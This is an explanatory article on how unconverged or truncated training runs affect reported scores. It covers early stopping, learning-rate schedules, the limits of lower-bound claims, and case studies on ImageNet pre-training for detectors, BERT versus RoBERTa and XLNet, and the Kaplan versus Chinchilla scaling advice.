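# Unconverged training runs and the reliability of reported capability estimates

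## Learning curves, training budgets and what a lower bound means

In machine learning, a training run teaches a model to do a task. A program shows the model examples and gradually adjusts its numerical settings, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Runs take time and money, and many end because the budget has run out, while the model is still improving. The researchers then report the score it had reached, and often add that this score is a lower bound on what their method can do, meaning that a longer run would score at least as well. This is sometimes true, depending on which quantity the score bounds and on details of the run that a published table may not show.

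### What happens in a training run

In each step of training, the model makes a prediction for every example in a batch, a small set of training examples. The program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a multiplier on each adjustment, sets the size of those changes. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples, but people who train language models more often count tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The training budget is the amount of training that researchers allow a run, measured in steps, epochs, tokens, hours or arithmetic operations.

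A model can memorize its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so researchers split their data into three parts. They train the model only on the training set. They use the validation set to check its progress and make choices such as the learning rate. The test set provides the score reported in the paper and should not influence any choice.

During the run, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The learning curve plots the validation score or loss against the amount of training. In its guidance on training pipelines, Google advises researchers to train for a fixed number of steps and then pick the checkpoint with the best validation score, because the best checkpoint is often not the last.

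### Why runs stop

A run has converged when further training under the same settings no longer improves the validation score by more than noise. This can be hard to recognise because the loss sometimes stays almost flat for many steps and then starts to fall again.

Early stopping automatically ends training once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of checks, called the patience. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) state the rule formally in *Don't stop me now*. With a patience of T, training ends at the first epoch t at which none of the last T epochs has beaten the score at epoch t − T. For example, if the patience is 8 and none of epochs 41 to 48 beats a record set at epoch 40, the run stops at epoch 48 and the researcher keeps the checkpoint from epoch 40.

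Early stopping was originally meant to prevent overfitting, in which the error on the training examples keeps falling while the error on new examples rises. It is awkward to apply because real validation curves can have many dips. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a curve from a small network with 16 dips before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest error came at epoch 205, but it was only 1.1% lower than the error reached by stopping soon after the first deep dip, at epoch 45. Over 1,296 runs, Prechelt found that slower stopping rules improved results by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

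Stopping too soon can reduce performance by much more than that. Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, then worked out where a patience of 20 would have ended each run. They compared the test score of the checkpoint that each procedure would have kept with the best test score in the full run. In one typical setting (a standard loss, with macro-F1, a score averaged over classes, as both the target and the signal to stop), the worst 5% of cases fell short by at least 17% when the researchers could choose among all checkpoints, and by at least 43% when the patience rule had also ended the training. A run stopped by patience has therefore not necessarily converged.

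A truncated run is one that reached its budget limit while its validation score was still improving. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of physical simulations, such as sound waves scattering in a maze, on 17 tasks with a cap of 12 hours per run. Seven of the 17 selected runs hit the cap with the validation error still falling, one of them after only four epochs. The other ten stopped because the validation error had not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Pincha and colleagues decline to call those runs converged either, because they had chosen the patience and the learning rates to suit the 12-hour cap.

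Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* describes a large class of work as compute-bound, meaning that the loss would keep falling with more training, so the budget has to set the limit. Even a laboratory that could afford longer runs may learn more from many short ones, because each tests another setting. The same guide estimates that runs of about 10% of the full length can answer many questions, but it warns that the answers may not hold at 20%, and still less at 100%. A common time limit also makes a comparison affordable, and fair in the sense that every run gets the same time. The 12-hour limit that Pincha and colleagues adopted came from the dataset's creators, who wanted illustrative results at low cost. Later papers used those results as serious baselines.

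### The schedule and the planned end

Researchers rarely keep the learning rate constant. A learning-rate schedule sets how the size of the updates changes over a run, usually falling towards zero at the end. Each batch is a small sample, so the direction computed from it is only roughly right, and at a high rate this noise makes the weights keep overshooting. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares training to travelling along a river valley, in which a high rate moves the weights quickly forward but also throws them from wall to wall, and the final decay lets them settle. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, also describes the very small rates at the end as a way to refine the solution.

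The most common plan for language models is the cosine schedule. Leaving aside a short warm-up, the rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is

rate(t) = r_min + ½ (r_max − r_min) (1 + cos(πt/T)).

The learning rate at any step depends on T, the planned number of steps. With the usual final rate of 10% of the peak, a run planned for 100,000 steps is still training at 55% of its peak rate at step 50,000, while a run planned for 50,000 steps has reached its final rate. Both models have seen the same amount of data, but the first will score worse because its weights are still oscillating.

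Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, confirmed with language models that, at each training length tested, the best model came from the run whose schedule ended there. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tuned a separate cosine run for each of six lengths, the longest 32 times the shortest, and found that mid-run checkpoints from longer schedules were clearly worse than runs planned to end at that point. The mid-run models have probably learned almost as much as the finished ones, however. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the weights over short stretches of a long cosine run, which damps their bouncing, the averaged models largely matched the shorter runs.

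A score from the middle of a schedule underestimates what the run would reach by the end, and the ranking of methods may change if some gain more than others from the final decay. The loss curve is often still falling at the end of a schedule, but extrapolating it would overstate further progress, because much of the fall comes from the decreasing learning rate, which is by then too low for the model to improve much more. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that runs resumed after a cosine schedule has ended do worse than runs with a schedule of the required length.

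The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English language models, describes a way to produce finished models without ending the main training run. The developers held the learning rate constant on the main run. Whenever they needed a finished model, they split off a copy and lowered the rate to zero on the copy alone, so the main run could continue.

### Three things a score might bound

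When authors call a score a lower bound, they may mean a bound on what this particular run would reach if it continued. They may mean what the method could reach with a larger budget and settings tuned for it. Or they may want to bound the difference between their method and another. These need separate arguments. (For a loss or an error, where smaller is better, a lower bound on performance is an upper bound on the number.)

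Continuing a run cannot lower its best validation score. Let v(t) be the validation score at check t, and let M(t) be the best score up to then. After one more check, M(t+1) is the larger of M(t) and v(t+1), so it cannot be smaller than M(t). This proof assumes nothing about learning. Even if the model gets worse, the earlier result is still available, provided that someone saved the checkpoint. Google draws the practical conclusion that results should never degrade with longer training if researchers save checkpoints often enough and choose among them properly.

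The proof covers only validation data. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours checkpoints that were lucky on those particular questions, and the luck does not carry over to the test set. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect in 75 language model fine-tuning runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They picked the best checkpoint using half of the evaluation questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

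A high validation score may also fail to carry over for other reasons. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models improve a system over repeated attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 59.2% on validation problems from a mathematics competition and 50.8% on the test problems. Some of that drop may be because the test problems were harder. Either way, the validation score was not a lower bound on the test score.

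In principle, the 12-hour result also bounds what the method could reach with more time, since a researcher with 36 hours can always use the old settings and stop after 12. But the bound may be too loose to be useful. Pincha and colleagues raised the cap from 12 to 36 hours on the sound-wave task and searched for settings again rather than continuing the old run. The error fell from 0.0229 to 0.0049, a factor of 4.7. The new settings had a larger network and a lower learning rate, which would have been too slow to win within 12 hours. The error was still falling after 36 hours. The 12-hour figure was therefore a valid bound on what the method could reach, but a very poor estimate of it.

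### Why two lower bounds do not bound a difference

Most papers report scores mainly to compare methods, but lower bounds on two scores don't establish which method is better. Suppose that method A scores 70 and method B scores 68, both in truncated runs, and that with enough training A would reach 72 and B would reach 75. Both reported scores are correct lower bounds, but a reader who concludes that A is 2 points better is wrong, because B would be 3 points better after enough training.

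If A still had x points to gain and B still had y, the final difference is (70 + x) − (68 + y), or 2 + x − y. We know only that x and y are not negative, so x − y could be positive or negative. A lower bound on A's lead requires a lower bound on A's final score and an upper bound on B's. If B had converged at 68, A's 70 would be enough to establish a lead of at least 2 points. Giving both methods the same budget does not help, because x and y depend on how quickly each method learns. But if the reader only wants to know which method does better within that budget, the measured difference is the answer, and no bound is needed.

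*Who Called?* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which zebra finch in a group made a call, reports a case similar to the invented one. It first trained two of its methods for 8 epochs and then, as a check, for 60. Averaged over three held-out experiments, Whisper-candidate led CST-former by 31.4% to 30.0% after the short runs but trailed by 30.3% to 33.7% after the long ones. I would not rely on the reversal itself because the margins are small. On another split of the data, where CST-former rose from 15.0% to 19.9%, the reported spread was ±5.7 points. But the short runs clearly underestimated the two methods by different amounts, since Whisper-candidate gained nothing from the extra 52 epochs on either measure.

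More training can also widen a gap without reversing it. *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) tests simplified versions of a network that predicts physical quantities such as the airflow around a car. On one task, a heavily simplified version had 2.43 times the error of the original after 10,000 steps and 3.24 times after 50,000, and the ratio was still growing. A milder simplification stayed within 4% of the original's error throughout.

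One kind of comparison remains valid even when training stops early. When Pincha and colleagues divide a published error by their own, the published error is fixed, so any further reduction in their own error would increase the ratio. The ratio is therefore a lower bound on how much the published error can be reduced, but not on the gap between two kinds of network, because the published runs had the same 12-hour cap and there is no record of which were still improving.

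### How the bound fails

Authors often report the last checkpoint, and for the last checkpoint the proof above does not hold. Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, trained a language model of 4.26 million parameters, a miniature of the Llama design, on a corpus of simple stories. Six runs, which differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements), each went to 20 million tokens. The mean validation loss, where lower is better, went like this:

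| Tokens (millions) | Mean validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.36 |
| 1 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 3.26 |
| 15 | 3.78 |
| 20 | 3.90 |

The loss at 20 million tokens was above 3.69. But if the money had run out at 1 million tokens, when the loss was dropping steeply, 3.69 would have looked like a very safe bound. The bound would have held only for someone who had kept the checkpoint from around 4 million tokens.

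The curve has the shape that overfitting produces, though Dwyer does not call it that and gives no figures for the training loss, which would help settle the question. Dwyer suggests that model size, repetition in the corpus, the learning-rate schedule and the token budget may all have contributed. The run used fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, while the common rule for compute-optimal training is about 20.

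Unstable training can do the same damage more suddenly, when the loss spikes or diverges. Hägele and colleagues report that raising the learning rate again to continue a run after its cosine schedule has ended causes loss spikes, and that training recovers from them only slowly.

Saved checkpoints protect against both of these, except when the researchers chose the checkpoint on the test data. The reported score then partly reflects luck, and a longer run whose checkpoint was chosen without the test data may well score lower. Selection on test data happens in published work. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects intruders from system logs, found direct selection on test labels in the code of four systems. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) estimates, over a large collection of datasets, that choosing the best of 19 configurations by test score raised the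 AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) by about 0.044 compared with choosing one at random. Part of that gain may be real, because the chosen configuration may be better than a random one.

A lower bound from one training run applies only to that run, because the same method with another seed may end below it. If a researcher trains five times and reports the best result, a typical longer run can fall short of that result even though all five runs would have improved with more training. Seed variation hardly matters in Dwyer's study, where the final losses of the six runs had a standard deviation of 0.036 against a rise of 1.1. Pincha and colleagues trained each selected configuration only once. Chance is unlikely to explain their 4.7-fold drop in error, but on the tasks where their result is within a few per cent of the published one, a second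 seed could change which is ahead.

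## Object detectors and BERT, two baselines that had been stopped too early

A new method may outperform an older one only because nobody trained the older one for long enough. Two papers, from 2018 and 2019, each report that most of a standard baseline's deficit disappeared when it was retrained on a larger budget. The first covers programs that find objects in photographs, and the second covers BERT, an early language model. Both systems are now outdated, and later experiments have confirmed some of the papers' conclusions and narrowed others.

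### Detectors without ImageNet

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. In the mid-2010s researchers usually built one in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they trained a network to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. This taught the network to recognise edges, textures and other features that it could reuse in the second stage, fine-tuning, when they continued training it on a smaller set of pictures with boxes. Detectors trained "from scratch", starting from random weights, did worse, and the few researchers who worked on them designed special networks for them. The conventional view was that an ordinary detector needed pre-training on ImageNet.

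He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, argued that the usual comparison was unfair, because a network that starts from random weights has to learn the edges and textures that a pre-trained one has already learned. They trained Mask R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, on COCO, a set of about 118,000 pictures of everyday scenes. They tried five schedule lengths, from 180,000 steps (a common fine-tuning schedule, known as 2×) to 540,000 (6×), and ran each with and without pre-training. The learning rate always fell tenfold for the last 60,000 steps and tenfold again for the last 20,000, so every score comes from a finished schedule. They kept the other settings that earlier researchers had tuned for pre-trained networks, which if anything favoured pre-training.

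Training from scratch also required a change in normalisation. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch. Detectors work on large pictures, and only two fitted on each processor, so these averages were unreliable. A pre-trained network can keep its averages from ImageNet, but a network with random weights has none, so He and colleagues switched both kinds of detector to methods that work with small batches, mainly group normalisation. Longer training alone might not have been enough. In *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), a detector trained from scratch with ordinary batch normalisation scored only 36.1 after a 4× schedule, while one with pre-training scored 38.2 after 1×.

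These scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. He and colleagues obtained the following results with two sizes of network, ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101:

| Schedule | Steps | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pre-trained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
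| 2× | 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 3× | 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 4× | 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 5× | 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 6× | 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

At 2×, the smaller network scored 3.5 points higher with pre-training than without it. Over the longer schedules, the pre-trained network gained 0.8 points and the one without pre-training gained 4.5, so the pre-trained network ended 0.2 points behind. Both scores at 2× were valid lower bounds, but the difference between them had the wrong sign as an estimate of the final difference between the two methods.

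The evidence that training from scratch catches up is strong, because it also did so with another normalisation method (39.3 against 39.0) and with a much larger network (50.9 against 50.3). The evidence that it overtakes is weaker, because the margins are a few tenths of a point and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. He and colleagues claim only that the detectors trained from scratch are no worse.

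The scores from scratch were also still rising at 6×, by about half a point over 5×, so these runs may have stopped early too. Li and colleagues got a slightly higher score from COCO alone by pre-training a detector on shrunken COCO pictures and then fine-tuning it briefly on full-sized ones. The detector reached 41.7 in 1.9 days of computing, compared with 41.1 in 2.4 days for a 6× run from scratch with group normalisation.

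### Counting the training that came before

The pre-trained detectors had already been trained extensively before they started on COCO. Kaiming He and colleagues compared pre-training plus a 2× schedule with a 6× schedule from scratch, assuming that pre-training takes 100 passes through ImageNet. The pre-trained detector would then process about 131 million images, and the detector trained from scratch about 8.5 million. But COCO images are much larger, so the totals in pixels are almost equal, at roughly 9.4 trillion and 9.1 trillion. He and colleagues suggest that pixels may be the better measure of how much training a detector needs.

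The right training budget for the comparison depends on the question it is meant to answer. A laboratory that can train for only 180,000 steps should start from ImageNet weights, which are free to download, and the 3.5-point lead at 2× correctly describes the benefit. But it was a mistake to conclude from that lead that an ordinary detector could not learn the task from COCO alone.

### Where more training does not help

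With less data, the catch-up eventually fails. He and colleagues repeated the experiment on parts of COCO, choosing new settings each time to suit the pre-trained detector. These are the best scores they report for the smaller network:

| COCO training pictures | Pre-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
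| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 pictures, the detector trained from scratch still caught up, but it needed 220,000 steps compared with 60,000 for the pre-trained one. With 1,000, it matched the pre-trained detector's training loss but did much worse on new pictures, and a separate search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4. On PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with about 15,000 training pictures, the detector trained from scratch reached 77.6 after 144,000 steps, compared with 82.7 for the pre-trained one after 18,000, and further training did not close the gap. He and colleagues suspect this is because PASCAL VOC has fewer objects per picture, about 2.3 compared with 7 in COCO.

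In these cases the baseline scored low because it had too little data, not because it was undertrained, so its score was a fair estimate of what it could do. On the full dataset, longer training closed the gap. A reader who sees only the scores after a short run cannot tell which of the two situations applies.

In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained every detector until more steps stopped helping, which removed training length as a factor. They varied the data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips, crops and rescaling). On the full COCO set, ImageNet pre-training raised the score by 0.3 points with the weakest augmentation and lowered it by 1.0 point with the strongest. With only a fifth of COCO, about 24,000 pictures, pre-training added 2.6 points even under the strongest augmentation. He and colleagues had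 found no benefit at 10,000 pictures, so the amount of data at which pre-training stops mattering must depend on the network and the settings.

Pre-training of another kind does raise the final score. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a newer type of network for up to 400 epochs from scratch and up to 100 after pre-training. The team included all three researchers from the 2018 paper. Their larger network scored 50.7 from scratch, 49.3 after the usual pre-training on ImageNet labels, and 53.3 after pre-training to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures without labels. Most of the methods had started to overfit by the longest schedules, so extra epochs would probably not have closed the gap between 50.7 and 53.3. The 2018 result therefore applies to pre-training on classification labels, not to pre-training in general.

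According to *Le-DETR* (2026), leading real-time detectors still start from networks pre-trained on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet. *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) reports that pre-training helps larger networks and that training from scratch becomes competitive only for extremely small ones.

### How BERT's successors got their lead

Google researchers released BERT in 2018. They trained it to predict about 15% of the tokens in a text, most of them hidden, and to judge whether two passages followed each other in the original document. Other researchers then fine-tuned it for tasks such as answering questions. Within a year several new models had beaten it, and their developers credited new training objectives and designs.

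One of the strongest was XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019). Like BERT, it predicts missing tokens, but it does so one at a time in a random order, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. The full XLNet was also trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and processed four times as many sequences, the stretches of up to 512 tokens that these models process at once. Any of these differences could have produced its lead over BERT.

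In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT with a better procedure, keeping its architecture and hidden-token objective. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and other researchers later made the same criticism of the large language models of 2020 to 2022. The table shows their results for the large version of each model on three tasks. SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about passages, some of them unanswerable. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive. The number of sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

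| Model | Text | Steps | Sequences (billions) | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 | 0.8 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 100,000 | 0.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 300,000 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 500,000 | 4.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
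| XLNet | 126 GB | 500,000 | 1.0 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |

RoBERTa's shortest run trained on roughly ten times as many tokens as BERT's, even though its 100,000 steps were only a tenth as many. Each step used a batch of about 8,000 sequences instead of 256, so the run covered three times as many sequences in total. The sequences were also longer on average, because BERT used short ones of 128 tokens for the first 90% of its steps, while RoBERTa used full-length ones throughout.

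### Which changes the paper separates

Training RoBERTa for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, on the same 160 GB of text, raised its scores by 1.7 points on SQuAD 2.0, 0.9 on MNLI and 0.8 on SST-2. Using more text for the same number of steps raised scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but the added text was also more varied, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of quantity and variety.

They tested some of the other changes one at a time on a smaller BERT, holding the amount of computation roughly constant:

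- Choosing new tokens to hide each time the model saw a passage, instead of reusing a fixed set, moved the three scores by 0.4 points or less.
- Dropping the task of judging whether two passages belong together, and filling each sequence with continuous text, added 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.7 on MNLI but cost 0.4 on SST-2.
- Raising the batch size from 256 to about 2,000, with proportionally fewer steps, added 0.5 points on MNLI. At about 8,000, the size they adopted, the gain was gone, but such large batches are easier to spread over many processors.

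The largest improvement in the table, from BERT to the shortest RoBERTa run, is also the hardest to explain. SQuAD 2.0 rose by 5.5 points and MNLI by 2.4 on a similar amount of text. That run combined all of the changes above with a new vocabulary, a retuned learning rate and the extra tokens. The changes tested individually produced gains too small to explain the jump, unless they reinforce each other. Longer training probably explains a large part of it, but the paper has no run that changes only the length of BERT's training.

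### XLNet after a fairer comparison

At 100,000 steps and 160 GB of text, RoBERTa had trained on slightly fewer sequences than the full XLNet and scored slightly lower on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. By 500,000 steps it scored higher on all three tasks, but it had then trained on four times as many sequences as XLNet. This shows that BERT's old objective could match XLNet's published scores, but not that it is as good as XLNet's objective, since XLNet might also have gained from longer training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the competing methods might improve with more tuning.

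For the final version of their paper, Yang and colleagues retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, including the batch size of about 8,000 and the 500,000 steps, on a similar quantity of text. XLNet still scored higher on most tasks, but by a smaller margin than before. On SQuAD 2.0, its lead had been 6.0 points over the original BERT when both were trained on 13 GB of text. The lead was 2.3 points over the best of three BERT variants trained with the same data and settings as XLNet, and 1.2 points over RoBERTa. On MNLI, the leads in the same three comparisons were 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points. The new method was probably an improvement, but a much smaller one than the first comparison suggested.

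Even the last figures leave the final gap between the two methods uncertain, because both runs were stopped early. Liu and colleagues expected their longest run to benefit from more training, and Yang and colleagues observed that XLNet was still underfitting its data when training ended.

Some later designs have kept their lead in more tightly controlled comparisons. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compared three French models of different generations trained on the same text. The one based on DeBERTaV3, a 2021 design, beat the one based on RoBERTa on every task, for example by 83.0 to 80.4 on question answering. It also beat the one based on ModernBERT, a 2024 design whose developers had reported better results than DeBERTaV3 without disclosing their training data. The ModernBERT model lost even though it made three passes through the text and the DeBERTaV3 model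 made only one, so a shortage of training cannot explain the result. The ModernBERT model did finish its three passes in about half the processor time that the DeBERTaV3 model needed for one.

### Undertrained for which task?

A model can be trained enough for one task but too little for another. For detectors trained from scratch, 180,000 steps were far too few for drawing boxes. The same number of steps was enough to match pre-training (65.6 against 65.5) on a related COCO task, locating joints and other key points on human bodies.

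Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) ran the most careful test of training length for BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT for 2 million steps, twice the original number, and kept intermediate checkpoints for five of them. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 1 million and 2 million steps and compared the results. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples of both the training runs and the test examples, and counted how often longer training did not produce better results.

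On MNLI, accuracy rose by 0.007, from 0.837 to 0.844, which is very unlikely to be chance (p below 0.001). On RTE, a small dataset that tests the same kind of inference, it rose by 0.011, but this could easily be noise (p = 0.141) because scores on a small test set vary more. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, it fell by 0.001 (p = 0.564).

The MNLI gain may also overstate the value of the second million steps, because the 1-million-step checkpoints come from the middle of 2-million-step schedules, where scores tend to be low.

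How closely a reproduction matches the original BERT also depends on how long it is trained, and no single training length reproduced all the published scores. After 1 million steps, Sellam and colleagues' models could match the original on SQuAD but lagged behind it on the GLUE tasks, which include MNLI, RTE and MRPC. After 2 million steps, they matched it on GLUE and exceeded it on SQuAD 2.0 by 1.9 to 2.9 points.

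In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed a smaller RoBERTa through 1 million training steps and fine-tuned 14 of its checkpoints on eight tasks. After 16% of the training, the model reached 97% of its best score on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. It took 32% of the training to reach the same level on SST-2. Tasks that need common sense, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, took much longer. The MNLI score fell towards the end of training, whereas Sellam and colleagues saw it rise. The two studies used different training text, and the RoBERTa study fine-tuned every checkpoint with the same settings, which may not have suited the later ones.

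Reaching 97% of the best score is also a loose standard for enough training. On SST-2, the large RoBERTa ended at 96.4, so a model could meet this standard while scoring almost 3 points lower. The large BERT trailed the longest RoBERTa run by less than that, so a model that met the standard could still look undertrained beside its competitors.

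## Kaplan, Chinchilla and losses read before the end of training

Researchers at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that the leading models were undertrained, as RoBERTa's developers had earlier. They blamed previous advice on how to divide a computing budget, which they said was based partly on losses measured midway through long training runs. Later experiments support their criticism of the models but not their explanation of why the advice was wrong.

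### A larger model or more training?

Researchers planning a large run usually know in advance how much computing they can afford. They can spend it on a larger model or on longer training. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four during backpropagation. If C is fixed, doubling the model halves the tokens. Training is compute-optimal when N and D give the lowest loss possible for that C.

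*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, which leaves C^0.27 for the tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put both exponents at about 0.5. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times more tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

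The difference grows with the budget. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher took about 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train. For that budget, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Formulas that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives from Kaplan's paper give about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens.

Both groups agreed that a compute-optimal run should stop well before convergence. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it should end with the loss about 10% above its converged value. Such a run reaches the same loss as a smaller model trained to within 2% of convergence, with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute. A loss that is still falling at the end of a run therefore doesn't by itself show that the run was badly planned.

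### Hoffmann's explanation

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. The learning rate rose during a 3,000-step warm-up and then followed a cosine schedule down to zero. They used the losses from every step after the warm-up to work out how loss depends on training length, so a single run supplied data for many lengths.

Kaplan et al. tried several learning rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant". But that test compared losses at the end of complete schedules, not partway through. They also acknowledged that short runs might work better with higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

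Hoffmann and colleagues objected to using the mid-run losses because a model partway through a long cosine schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there. An analyst who treats the two as equal will underestimate how well a model can do with short training.

Hoffmann and colleagues say only that this "eventually contributes" to favouring larger models. Presumably it does so because the error is large for short runs and disappears at 130 billion tokens, where the schedule ends. The analyst would then recommend too many tokens at small budgets, where short runs are best, and about the right number at large budgets. As the budget rises, the recommended number of tokens would therefore grow too slowly and the recommended model size too quickly.

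To support the objection, Hoffmann et al. trained models with cosine schedules up to five times longer than the run. Results were clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. This confirmed that mid-run losses are too high, but it did not show that they change the best split between N and D.

For their own estimates, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and matched the schedules to the length of training. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

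- They trained each model size with four schedule lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each budget. The exponent was 0.50, and every point they selected came from the last 15% of a run.
- They fixed nine budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to the final losses to find the lowest point. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the final results, which gave 0.46.

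### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, using about the same amount of compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
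| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on only about one. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had fewer than two. The scores of Gopher and GPT-3 were therefore very loose lower bounds on what models of their size could do.

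Besides being trained for longer, Chinchilla used a newer optimizer and stored its weights more precisely. The new optimizer and the added precision together gave clearly better results in a 680-million-parameter model, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. In smaller tests, the new optimizer overtook the old one only about 80% of the way through the schedule. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have contained more of the test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on results such as WikiText-103.

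A smaller, better-controlled experiment compared two models at 10^21 operations, with the same batch size and peak learning rate. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to Hoffmann's recommendation, beat the one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's. Both experiments support Hoffmann's advice, but neither explains why Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer.

### Testing the explanation

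In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected its features one by one, using more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion.

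| Version of the method | Exponent for model size | Model growth for 10× compute | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8× | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 5.1× | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 4.0× | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 3.7× | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 3.1× | 14 to 16 |

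Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after the warm-up. The reproduced figure is higher than 0.73 because it corresponds to Kaplan and colleagues' estimate before they adjusted for batch size, which was 0.88. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted estimate, getting 0.717.

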